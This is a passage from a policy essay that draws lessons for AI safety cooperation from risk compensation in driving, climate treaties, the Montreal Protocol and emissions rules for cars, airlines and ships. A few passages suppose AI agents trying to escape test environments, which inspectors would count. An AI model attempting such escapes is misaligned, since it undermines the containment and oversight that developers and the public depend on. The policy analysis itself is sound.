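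Trust can also disappear after sharing begins. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear threats. In July 2026, NTI helped bring experts from both countries to the centre to keep unofficial talks going.

The Soviet case also resembles the table of steps and hazards. Better locks reduced the danger from each weapon, but the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 3,000 nuclear warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. The locks almost certainly did not cause this growth, which had much more to do with the Cuban missile crisis and the American arsenal, but sharing them did nothing to stop it. Limits on numbers came from separate treaties, which took many more years to negotiate.

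### Roads and race tracks

Researchers have tested risk compensation most thoroughly on drivers. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) studied the safety features that the US government began requiring in new cars in the 1960s. He concluded that fewer people in cars died, but drivers took more risks and more pedestrians died, so total road deaths did not fall.

Later evidence was more favorable to regulation. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts cut deaths overall, though by less than the US government had estimated. They found no significant sign that belts made people drive more carelessly. Their evidence is stronger than Peltzman's because they compared states as seat belt use changed at different times, while he relied mainly on how national deaths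 departed from earlier trends.

Other safety devices have helped less than seat belts. In Munich in the 1980s, K. M. Aschenbrenner and Bernhard Biehl compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers tended to drive more aggressively. Drivers feel better brakes on every trip and can use them to go faster, but they notice a seat belt's protection only in a crash.

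Competition also seems to matter. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. AI developers resemble racing drivers more than commuters, because going faster than a rival can win them the market.

An AI company also endangers people outside the race, as Peltzman's drivers endangered pedestrians. A seat belt protects the driver, who chooses the speed, but most victims of an AI accident would have no say in how fast the developer worked. Drivers also face speed limits and police, so the seat belt studies measured the effect of a safety device where speed was already restricted. They are weak evidence for what would happen with AI developers who face no similar limit.

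The comparison suggests sharing different kinds of AI safety work in different ways. Methods that make an agent more reliable are like anti-lock brakes, because a company can respond immediately by letting the agent work longer without supervision. Secure test environments and emergency shutdown systems are more like seat belts, so they are better candidates for sharing without a limit on speed. A company that trusted the containment might still run riskier tests.

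### Evidence from AI companies

Nobody has measured what AI companies do after a safety improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that careful companies may lose ground to rivals. It also says there is limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that several developers have adopted.

The most suggestive case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for making models follow instructions. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 pushed Google and others to release their own chatbots, so the method helped start the commercial race. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, argued in 2023 that the work had probably still done more good than harm. Nobody can observe how fast the race would have gone without it, and one case can't show how companies usually respond.

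A better test would start when a group of developers adopted the same safety method. Researchers would need the rate of serious incidents per million hours of agent work, the total number of incidents, and how long agents worked without human approval. If the rate halved but the hours of agent work doubled, the extra use would have offset the whole safety gain. If the rate halved and total incidents fell by nearly half, sharing would have worked much as its supporters hope.

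Incident counts would miss the risk of a rare catastrophe, so researchers would also need to track how long companies tested each model and how much computing power they gave to safety work. Release dates alone would mislead, since AI now speeds up research independently of safety work. Comparing members of the Frontier Model Forum with outsiders such as xAI would help separate the effect of shared safety technology from this general speedup, although companies that join may already be more careful. The companies hold most of these figures and would have to give an outsider records from before the technology was introduced, because later records alone can't show what changed.

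## What technology partnerships and sector targets achieved in climate policy

Governments had a similar argument about climate change between 1997 and 2009. Some wanted binding limits on emissions, and others wanted to share clean technology and let each country decide how much to cut. Governments and industries tried versions of both, so there are results to compare.

### The Kyoto Protocol

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and it took effect in February 2005. It gave industrialised countries legally binding emission targets for 2008 to 2012 that together required a cut of about 5 percent from 1990 levels. The European Union had to cut by 8 percent, while Australia negotiated the right to increase its emissions by 8 percent. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

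The protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. This participation threshold protected early members from having to make cuts while few others did. It also gave Russia considerable bargaining power, because the treaty could not reach 55 percent without Russia once the United States had refused to join.

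The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was weak. A country had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent of it, but it could avoid this by not accepting another target. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving the protocol.

*Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol reduced domestic emissions by about 7 percent in the countries with targets, but had "at best no effect" on global emissions. Those countries imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, an effect called leakage.

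### The Asia-Pacific Partnership

The United States and Australia, which had both rejected Kyoto's targets, launched the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate in January 2006 with China, India, Japan and South Korea. Canada joined in 2007. The six founders produced about 48 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, and China and India could join without accepting any limit on their growth. The charter described the partnership as voluntary and not legally binding, with no emission targets, timetables or means of enforcement.

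The case for the Partnership came largely from the Australian government's economic research bureau. *Perspectives on international climate policy* (Ford, Matysek and colleagues, 2006) compared several futures with one in which climate policy did not change. It estimated that if Kyoto's members kept their first targets until 2050, global emissions that year would be about 4 percent lower. If better technology spread around the world and the Partnership's members also captured the carbon from new power plants, emissions would be about 23 percent lower.

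The comparison favoured technology because the modellers assumed that people would use it. In their model, every new coal and gas plant captured its carbon from 2015 in the United States, Australia and Japan, and from 2020 in the other three countries, although capture makes electricity more expensive and the Partnership did not require it. Even under these assumptions, global emissions would have roughly doubled between 2001 and 2050. A forecast that shared safety methods will make AI safer has the same weakness if it assumes that every developer will use them.

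#### Money and projects

Australia pledged A$100 million over five years to the Asia-Pacific Partnership. The Bush administration proposed $52 million for the 2007 budget year, according to the government fact sheet *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* (2006). By October 2007 the U.S. Department of State described the American contribution as "up to $47 million". The Partnership had more than 100 projects by then, so the American money averaged less than half a million dollars per project.

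Eight task forces ran the projects. Five covered industries that use a lot of energy (aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, coal mining and steel), and three covered energy supply. Their work included training, handbooks on efficient technology, and visits in which foreign experts inspected a factory and recommended improvements.

The State Department's examples of success were mostly forecasts. It expected voluntary efficiency labels on Chinese televisions to save 17.7 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. It also credited a $500,000 grant with attracting $120 million for a Chinese power plant that would burn methane from coal mines. But the plant was also part of an older international methane programme, so it is hard to know how much of the investment the Partnership caused.

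Independent assessments found little measurable effect. Yu (2019), in *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization*, examined a flagship cement project that trained more than 1,500 researchers and engineers, mainly to help Chinese companies measure their energy use. The project's final report counted training events and workshops, but nobody checked whether the companies had improved. The project also ended without filling the data gaps it had set out to fill. The Frontier Model Forum's claim that its exchanges have led to improvements would be more convincing if it published figures on those improvements, which the cement project never collected.

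The Partnership formally ended on 5 April 2011, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Regional Public Goods*. Yu says the United States terminated it, leaving many projects unfinished and transferring others to newer bodies. Companies had liked the cooperation, but the Partnership gave them little money and had no support from the European Union or environmental groups. Yu thinks a club of governments needs to offer something valuable to the governments themselves.

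The Clean Energy Ministerial, which the United States launched in 2010, has lasted longer. It also shares technology but concentrates on helping officials write policies, and some of its work has become national standards. This is a reason to share AI safety tests with regulators as well as rival developers, since a regulator can turn a good test into a requirement.

### Sector targets from Bali to Copenhagen

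At the Bali climate conference in December 2007, governments began negotiating what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period. Rich countries wanted China and India to take on some obligations, and sector targets seemed easier to accept than an economy-wide limit. Bodansky (2007), in *International Sectoral Agreements in a Post-2012 Climate Framework*, considered sector targets a second-best option because a country can no longer make its cuts wherever they are cheapest. But a steel agreement could cover most steelmakers even if their governments would never agree on a national target.

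Japan wanted negotiators to build national targets from the bottom up, by estimating how much each industry could cut its emissions with the best available technology. This would have suited Japan, whose factories were already efficient and so had less left to cut. For developing countries, Japan proposed limits mostly on emissions per unit of output. A steel industry could then grow at any rate if it made each tonne more cleanly.

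Other proposals relied on rewards. Under sectoral crediting, a country's steel industry that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel might accept a "no-lose" target of 1.8. If it gets down to 1.7 while making 100 million tonnes of steel, it earns credits for 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth $200 million at $20 a tonne. If it only gets down to 1.9, it earns no credits but pays no penalty. Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, by contrast, awarded credits to individual projects.

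Whether the credits represent a real saving depends on the baseline. If the industry would have reached 1.7 anyway, they represent none, but the foreign company that buys them can still use them to emit more. Rewards can also encourage the activity that causes the problem. De Coninck, Fischer and colleagues (2008) explain in *International technology-oriented agreements to address climate change* that some chemical plants earned credits for destroying a potent greenhouse gas that they produced while making a refrigerant. This gave them a reason to keep making the refrigerant, because they were paid both for the refrigerant and for destroying the gas. A scheme that paid AI developers for each dangerous behaviour they removed from a model could similarly reward those whose models had the most to begin with.

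#### Why China and India refused

China and India accepted technology transfer because it brought equipment, training and possibly money without limiting their growth. They suspected benchmarks, meaning standards such as a maximum level of emissions per tonne of steel, of being protectionist because rich countries might have taxed or blocked steel from plants that missed them.

Baron, Reinaud and colleagues (2007), in *Sectoral Approaches to Greenhouse Gas Mitigation*, found that some of the world's most efficient plants were in developing countries, although rich countries were more efficient on average. Developing countries' resistance to sector targets was therefore not just an attempt to shield inefficient factories from scrutiny. Fairness also mattered, because rich countries had caused most of the warming so far and the 1992 climate convention had accepted that countries had different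 responsibilities.

The wording agreed at Bali was closer to the Chinese and Indian view. It mentioned "cooperative sectoral approaches", but tied them to the part of the convention on developing and transferring technology. The Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 contained no sector targets. It set up a "Technology Mechanism" to speed up technology transfer, and rich countries promised developing countries close to $30 billion for 2010 to 2012. China and India announced limits on emissions per unit of economic output, but these were voluntary and covered most of the economy, so they gave foreign steelmakers no benchmark to enforce.

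### What industries did on their own

While governments argued, several industries set up schemes of their own.

| Industry | What companies agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | A common way to count carbon dioxide; each company chose its own target | Emissions per tonne fell by about an eighth from 1990 to 2006, but total emissions rose by about a third |
| Steel | Shared data and joint research on cleaner steelmaking | No industry-wide cut; emissions per tonne stayed at roughly 1.8 to 1.9 tonnes |
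| Aluminium | Cut perfluorocarbons (PFCs) per tonne by 80 percent from 1990 to 2010 | Met the target several years early |
| Semiconductors | Cut total PFC emissions by 10 percent by 2010, from 1995 levels for most members | Cut them by 32 percent |

The cement scheme began with ten companies that made about a quarter of the world's cement. Their common accounting method made it possible to compare one company with another. Some members improved, and Lafarge met its own target of cutting emissions per tonne by 20 percent. But output grew by about half between 1990 and 2006, much faster than emissions per tonne fell, so total emissions rose. Total AI risk can rise in the same way if each release becomes safer but companies release more models.

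Aluminium companies did better partly because cutting PFCs saved them money. The gases form when the ore in a smelting cell runs low and the voltage jumps, which also wastes electricity and interrupts production. Chipmakers used PFCs to clean their equipment, and newer cleaning methods wasted less gas and could be faster. Scientists have measured more of these gases in the air than official inventories account for, so the real cuts may have been smaller than the companies reported.

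These targets also covered a small part of the problem. The power stations that supply aluminium smelters are a larger source of emissions, especially in China, where most of that electricity came from coal, but producers did much less to cut their carbon dioxide. Doing so could mean moving a smelter or paying more for power.

### How AI compares with these industries

Meckling and Chung's four conditions for industry self-regulation help explain the results. The figures for aluminium, cement and steel come from Baron and colleagues and are for 2004 or 2005.

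| | Aluminium | Cement | Steel | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform product | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Similar uses, but abilities differ |
| Share made by the ten largest companies | 54% | Under 25% | 26% | Nearly all |
| Share traded between countries | 75% | 6% | 32% | Most models are available in many countries |
| Measurable output | PFCs per tonne | Carbon dioxide per tonne | Carbon dioxide per tonne | No agreed measure of risk |

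The cement industry had a uniform product and an agreed way to measure emissions, but it had many producers and few competed across borders. It did not get beyond good data and company targets. Aluminium had fewer producers and much more trade, so each company had more reason to want its competitors included in an agreement. AI resembles aluminium more than cement in both respects, and it is even more concentrated.

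A similar target for AI would be harder to measure. Smelters can calculate their emissions by recording how many minutes the voltage faults last and multiplying by a factor established in earlier tests. AI companies could also keep counts, such as how often an agent tries to escape its test environment or how many hours it works without human approval. But nobody has a factor that converts those counts into the chance of a catastrophe, and because no such catastrophe has happened, there is no data to check an estimate against.

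A sector agreement for AI would therefore have to start with what an inspector can observe. It could require a company to test every model in a sealed environment, report each escape and wait 30 days before release. An inspector can tell whether the company waited but would find it much harder to judge whether the wait made the model safe, so a company could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

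### Barrett's argument for technology standards

Barrett argues that governments should agree to change the technology whole industries use instead of asking countries to cut emissions one by one. He starts from a model in which each country's emissions fall as it raises its carbon tax. If emissions without a tax are 1, a tax of *t* reduces them to *e*^(−*t*/*b*), where *b* measures how hard emissions are to cut.

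Suppose ten identical countries each suffer $10 of damage from every tonne that anyone emits, and *b* is $100. A country acting alone ignores the damage to the other nine, so it sets a tax of $10 and cuts its emissions by about 10 percent. If all ten cooperate, they set the tax at $100, the total damage from a tonne, and cut their emissions by about 63 percent.

| What countries do | Gain to each country, per tonne it would otherwise emit |
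|---|---|
| All ten act alone | $9 |
| All ten cooperate | $37 |
| One acts alone while nine cooperate | $57 for the one that acts alone |

Every country prefers full cooperation to none, but each would gain another $20 by dropping out while the others kept cooperating. AI developers face the same prisoner's dilemma over slowing down.

A technology standard can change these incentives if the technology gets cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt it. Suppose a clean technology costs $65 more per tonne than the old one if no other country uses it, and $10 less for each other country that does. A country that switches also gains $10 per tonne from the climate damage it avoids at home. If three others have switched, the extra cost is $35, so switching loses money. If six others have, the extra cost is $5, so switching pays, and each later country gains more.

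Each of the ten countries does better to switch to the new technology once six others have. A treaty that takes effect only when seven countries have joined would therefore give each member a reason to stay and each outsider a reason to join, with no need for punishment. Without the treaty, all ten might keep the old technology, because the first to switch would lose $55. Barrett compares this with rules on oil tankers, which spread once the major ports required certain equipment.

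Governments can also pay for research to make the new technology cheap enough to have a tipping point, or to lower the tipping point it already has. Barrett cites an estimate that public and private research accounted for 59 percent of the fall in the cost of solar panels, and larger factories for 22 percent. He does not treat research as a substitute for limits, and in *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution* (2009) he called a price on carbon essential, partly because companies have little reason to develop clean technology without one.

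De Coninck and colleagues call Barrett's claim that climate technologies have tipping points "highly speculative". Capturing carbon from a coal plant will probably always cost more than releasing it, however many countries do it. Narita and Wagner add in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* that countries are also less sure whether to adopt a technology when its value depends on what others do. In the example, a government that expected only three others to switch would be right to wait.

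Some AI safety measures could have a tipping point. If enough websites required AI agents to carry a verified identity, developers would have to provide one or lose access to those sites, and each new website that joined would make the system more useful. Cloud companies could have a similar effect by refusing to run models without certain security checks. Lengthy testing before release does not work this way, because it delays a developer however many rivals do the same, although the developer loses fewer customers if they all wait. Barrett's argument therefore supports standardising identification and security, but gives little reason to expect that a limit on speed would enforce itself.

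### Evidence on technology agreements

De Coninck and colleagues reviewed existing and proposed technology agreements in climate policy and other fields. They sorted the agreements by whether members had to share knowledge, carry out joint research, transfer technology, or adopt a particular technology.

Knowledge-sharing agreements were cheap and popular but had little environmental effect on their own. Members of two US-led forums, one on carbon capture and one on hydrogen, mainly attended meetings, and de Coninck and colleagues could not establish that either forum had directly affected research. They put the Asia-Pacific Partnership, then only about two years old, in the same group. Knowledge sharing worked best when a technology was already cheap and people simply did not know about it. A well-tested defence against jailbreaks would meet both conditions.

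There is better evidence that cooperation helps people invent things. *International Technology Agreements for Climate Change* used patents from 33 rich countries between 1970 and 2009 to study energy research agreements run through the International Energy Agency. Membership increased joint invention, and extending it to more countries would have raised joint invention in wind power and fuel cells by about 90 percent. Patents do not show whether anyone installed the inventions, so the agreements may still have had only a small effect on emissions.

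Joint research worked best on basic science with little commercial value. CERN, the European physics laboratory, succeeded partly because members pay according to the size of their economies, but it received too few offers when it asked for separate contributions to its largest particle accelerator. AI companies might similarly find it easier to fund basic research on how models work than to pool methods that improve their products.

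Funding can also disappear when priorities change. In 1980 the United States, Japan and West Germany agreed to pay for a $1.5 billion plant that would turn coal into liquid fuel. The Reagan administration then cut the budget and the project was cancelled, partly because oil prices had stabilised. An AI safety fund could be just as vulnerable after a bad quarter if each company decided every year whether to contribute.

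Only agreements that required or strongly rewarded the use of a technology looked capable of replacing emission limits, and only within one industry. In 2001 the European Union set a goal of getting 12 percent of its energy from renewable sources by 2010, with national targets for electricity that carried no penalties. Some years later, the European Commission expected the countries that were then members to reach about 10 percent. In 2009 the EU made national targets binding, aiming for 20 percent by 2020, and it reached about 22 percent. Wind and solar power became much cheaper in those years, so the binding targets were not the only cause.

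### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It combined limits on these chemicals with trade rules and funding. Industrialised countries initially agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries had ten more years to comply. The treaty took effect after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of the world's consumption, ratified it.

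Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty or, later, sell to them. As more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank until staying out made little commercial sense, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* compares these trade limits to the control over port access that made the oil tanker rules effective.

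Trade rules did not satisfy poorer countries, which faced the cost of converting their factories. India at first refused to join and planned to expand its CFC production. In 1990, members created a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of compliance, including new equipment, training and patent fees. Donors pledged $2.1 billion between 1991 and 2005. The payments protected rich countries' own progress, because growing CFC use in China and India would have cancelled much of it. India joined in 1992, and every country has since ratified the treaty.

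Members also made the limits stricter. In 1990, they agreed to stop producing CFCs in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Members can therefore respond to better science in months or a few years. An AI treaty with a similar procedure could replace an outdated test without reopening the whole agreement.

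CFCs also warm the planet, and Barrett cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to. De Coninck and colleagues warn against treating the Montreal Protocol as a model for climate policy, because CFCs had cheap substitutes, while fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. A fund to cover developing countries' extra climate costs would also have to be many times larger than the Montreal Protocol's fund.

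Outsiders can also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and the emissions fell. No instrument can similarly detect an unreported training run from another continent, so an AI treaty would depend much more on inspectors inside data centres.

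An AI agreement could copy the CFC trade rules by allowing advanced chip sales only to countries whose developers accept inspection. Nvidia and a few other companies supply most of these chips, just as a few chemical companies supplied most CFCs. But refrigerator makers needed new CFCs every year, whereas people can keep using a model they have already downloaded. Neither a trade ban nor an emergency order can recall it. Chip limits could still slow the next model and restrict how widely people run the current one.

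### Breadth and strictness

The Kyoto Protocol set demanding requirements for too few countries, while the Asia-Pacific Partnership required almost nothing of members that produced nearly half the world's emissions. Neither measurably reduced global emissions. The Montreal Protocol started with moderate limits, used trade measures and funding to bring in almost every country, and then tightened the limits. Among the agreements discussed here, it provides the best evidence that an agreement can eventually be both broad and strict.

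The cases do not prove that Montreal's design would work elsewhere. Governments tend to accept strict rules when the cost is low, so cheap substitutes may explain both the strict limits and the high participation. Kyoto might still have failed even with trade measures and a large fund, because giving up coal was much more expensive than giving up CFCs. The Partnership's failure is weak evidence against technology sharing in general, since it had little money and lasted only five years.

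For AI, the nearest equivalent of a cheap substitute is a safety measure that hardly delays a product, such as better containment during testing. Developers could require such measures of one another fairly soon. Limiting how quickly they build more capable models would be a much bigger sacrifice. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic adopted such a limit alone, they would be in much the same position as Kyoto's members, unless governments or large customers refused to buy from developers that stayed out.

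## What happened to sector commitments for cars, aircraft and ships

Carmakers, airlines and shipping companies have all negotiated over industry-wide targets. They could all measure carbon dioxide in the same units, an advantage AI developers lack. European carmakers set a voluntary target in 1998, missed it, and then became subject to a law with fines. The global scheme for airlines has so far applied only to countries that volunteered. Governments approved binding rules for ships in April 2025 but have since twice postponed adopting them.

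### The carmakers' promise of 1998

In 1995 the average new car sold in the European Union emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. EU governments wanted to cut this to 120 grams by 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament called for legal limits, but the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, negotiated with the industry instead. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would average 140 grams by 2008. Its members included Volkswagen, Renault, Fiat and the European arms of Ford and General Motors. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009, and the three groups together sold about 90 percent of the cars in the EU, according to DieselNet, a reference site on engine emissions.

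In return, the carmakers wanted to avoid regulation. They made their commitment, annexed to the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998), on the assumption that it was a "complete and sufficient substitute" for any new limits on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide. The Commission accepted this, but announced in its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) that it would propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress, unless the cause was beyond the carmakers' control.

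The promise was much more precise than the White House accord on AI. It set a numerical target, a deadline and an official test, and the Commission planned to check the results against government data. But the target was collective, so no single company could break it. The World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* pointed out that the public never learned how the carmakers had divided the work among themselves. A company that cut its emissions quickly would have borne the cost alone and shared the credit with its rivals. In *For once, some good news about car makers and CO2*, written for the campaign group Transport & Environment, Curtis blamed the lack of any punishment for failure or reward for doing better.

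The interim check was also too lenient. The Commission had asked for an average of 165 to 170 grams by 2003, and ACEA beat this with 162.5. But a steady decline from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have reached about 158 in 2003, so the carmakers passed the check while behind schedule. Around that time an unnamed EU official predicted an average of 145 to 148 grams in 2008, according to the trade publication Just Auto, but the actual average was higher still.

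ACEA's average in 2008 was 152.3 grams, about 12 above the target, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). The Japanese and Korean carmakers missed their 2009 target by less than 3 grams, and the recession helped them get that close. The European companies had made almost three-quarters of the promised cut, but they would have made some of it anyway. Diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than similar petrol cars, rose from under a quarter of western European sales in 1995 to more than half in 2007.

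### The 2009 regulation

In February 2007, almost two years before the deadline, the Commission gave up on the promise and set out plans for a law, which the EU adopted in April 2009. New cars had to average 130 grams. Each manufacturer now had its own limit, which was looser for companies that sold heavier cars. The share of each company's fleet that counted towards its limit rose from 65 percent in 2012 to 100 percent in 2015. A second target of 95 grams followed for 2020.

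At first, the fine was €5 per car for the first gram above the limit, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company that sold a million cars and was 4 grams over would have paid €140 million. Since 2019 every gram has cost €95 per car, so the same company would pay €380 million. Volkswagen missed its 2020 target by about half a gram and set aside more than €100 million for the fine.

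The table gives the average for all new cars sold in the EU, in grams per kilometre on the official test. The figures up to 2009 come from the Commission and the later ones from the European Environment Agency.

| Period | Start and end | Change per year | Rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 186 to 172.2 | −2.8 | Voluntary promise from 1998 |
| 2000–2007 | 172.2 to 158.7 | −1.9 | Voluntary promise |
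| 2007–2009 | 158.7 to 145.7 | −6.5 | Law planned, then adopted |
| 2009–2015 | 145.7 to 119.5 | −4.4 | Binding target of 130 grams |
| 2016–2019 | 118.1 to 122.3 | +1.4 | No tighter target until 2020 |

Emissions fell more than twice as fast between 2009 and 2015 as they had between 2000 and 2007. The even faster fall from 2007 to 2009 is harder to interpret because the financial crisis pushed buyers towards smaller cars and several governments paid people to scrap old ones. The European Commission thought both had contributed, along with carmakers preparing for the law. Several countries also began taxing cars by their carbon dioxide emissions in those years.

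Emissions trends after 2015 strengthen the case that the law mattered. Once carmakers had met the 130-gram target, average emissions stopped falling and then rose, as buyers turned to sport utility vehicles and away from diesel. The average then fell by about 14 grams in 2020, when the 95-gram target began to apply. Governments were also subsidising electric cars at the time, so the target was not the only cause of the drop.

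The official figures greatly exaggerate the improvement on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars emitted about 9 percent more in real driving than in the official test in 2001, and about 42 percent more in 2015. By those figures, real emissions fell by only about 15 grams, from 185 to 170, while the test average fell by 50. Carmakers had learned to prepare cars for the test, for example by using special tyres. The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017 and has since required new cars to record how much fuel they use.

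#### Loosening the 2035 target

EU law requires the average emissions of new cars to be 100 percent lower in 2035 than in 2021, which would effectively end sales of new petrol and diesel cars. In December 2025 the Commission, under pressure from Germany, Italy and the carmakers, proposed a cut of 90 percent instead, according to Mediafax's *Mașinile pe benzină și motorină, salvate după 2035*. On 4 November 2026 the Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for 87.5 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Carmakers could make up another 7.5 points with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU.

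France and Germany want carmakers to cut emissions by 90 percent without having to offset the rest. Carmakers would still have to cut emissions by 55 percent by 2030, but Fakti.bg's *The ban on internal combustion engines may be postponed* says they could average their results from 2029 to 2031.

A binding target can therefore weaken too. But the full Parliament and the member governments must agree before this one changes, whereas ACEA could miss its 140-gram target without anyone's approval. Carmakers have to plan for the existing rule until it changes.

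### Airlines and CORSIA

The Kyoto Protocol left international flights out of countries' targets and asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, to deal with them. Fifteen years later ICAO had no binding measure, and the EU acted alone. From January 2012, it required airlines using its airports to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide emitted over the whole length of each flight. A plane from Beijing to Frankfurt would have needed permits for its emissions over China.

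China told its airlines not to take part, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the transportation secretary to forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012 the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. ICAO's members agreed the next year to design a global scheme, and in 2016 they adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, or CORSIA. The European charge probably sped up the talks, because governments that opposed it needed to offer an alternative. CORSIA was much cheaper for their airlines than the European charge.

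CORSIA lets airlines increase their emissions but requires them to buy carbon credits for their combined emissions above a baseline, now 85 percent of 2019 emissions on the routes covered. Each credit represents a tonne of emissions that a project elsewhere has avoided or removed, for example by protecting a forest. If the covered flights emit 400 million tonnes in a year and the baseline is 340 million, the excess is 15 percent of the total, so each airline buys credits for 15 percent of its own emissions, even if it has not grown.

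Credits sell for about $12 to $13 a tonne, according to *First global airline emissions scheme faces 'a litmus test'* (2026). In the example, an airline that cut its emissions by a tonne would save about $2 in credits. A passenger whose seat accounted for half a tonne on a long flight would add about $1 to the airline's costs. The scheme therefore gives airlines very little reason to change how they fly.

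#### Who takes part

Countries could choose whether to join the pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023, and the first phase, from 2024 to 2026. Airlines owed nothing for the pilot phase because the pandemic had kept emissions below the baseline. About 130 countries joined the first phase, and their airlines must buy credits for it by the end of January 2028 or face penalties.

CORSIA becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027 for countries that meet ICAO's criteria, with some exemptions. ICAO's July 2026 list has 134 countries for that year, according to Financial Express' *India's airlines face new carbon-credit rules in 2027* (2026). India stayed out of the voluntary phases to give its airlines time to grow, but is now joining. CAPA's *China to participate in CORSIA for 2027 to 2029* reports that China will take part in those years.

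CORSIA covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part, and then it covers every airline on that route. An Indian airline and a British one will both owe credits for flights between Delhi and London. This removes most of the competitive disadvantage of joining, which may help explain why so many countries volunteered.

#### Too few credits

Airlines will need credits for 169.5 million to 214.8 million tonnes of CO2 for the first phase, but only about 43 million are available, according to CAPA's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2* (2026). After scandals over fraudulent projects, ICAO set strict rules on which credits count. Some developing countries are also reluctant to sell credits they may need for their own climate targets. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has formed an alliance to raise the supply to 225 million to 250 million by spring 2027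 (IATA, 2026).

ICAO leaves penalties to national governments. Britain has proposed a fine of £100 for each tonne an airline fails to cover, about ten times the current price of a credit. If the shortage lasts, governments will have to either relax the rules or fine airlines for failing to buy credits that nobody is selling. Even if airlines had to offset 200 million tonnes at $13 a credit, the first phase would cost them about $2.6 billion over three years, less than 0.1% of their revenue. Governments have shown through CORSIA that they will join a broad binding scheme when it costs their companies little, but not yet that they will enforce it.

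### The Net-Zero Framework for ships

In 2023 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, set a target of net-zero emissions by around 2050. In April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The rules would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to IMO (2025).

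The framework measures greenhouse gases per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, including the gases from producing it. It sets two targets for each year, and ships that miss them buy "remedial units". The average in 2008 was 93.3 grams per megajoule. In 2028 the easier target would be 89.6 grams and the stricter one 77.4. A ship still at 93.3 would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the easier target and $100 a tonne for those between the two, or about $2.60 per gigajoule of fuel in total.

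Conventional fuel in Singapore cost $22.78 per gigajoule in October 2026 and sustainable methanol cost $48.47, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). The charge would therefore have raised the cost of conventional fuel by about 12 percent but closed only a tenth of the gap with methanol. The framework would also have let ships that beat the stricter target sell their surplus, and it would have used the money from remedial units to reward clean ships and help poorer countries.

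#### Two postponements

The vote to adopt the framework was due in October 2025. In the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, published by the US Department of Commerce, four members of Trump's cabinet called the framework "a global carbon tax on Americans" and warned of retaliation. They claimed that even small vessels would pay millions of dollars. Ships below 5,000 gross tonnage would have paid nothing, and a larger ship burning 5,000 tonnes of ordinary fuel would have paid about half a million dollars in 2028, though the charge would have risen later.

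Days before the meeting, the United States threatened countries that voted for the framework (Shakil and Baertlein, *US Threatens States that Back IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2025). It was considering blocking their ships from American ports, restricting visas and imposing sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then proposed a year's delay, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported that some countries that had backed the framework in April voted for the delay, and that delegates blamed "outside pressures" more than the text. Lloyd's List reported that China, which had openly supported the framework, also voted for the delay.

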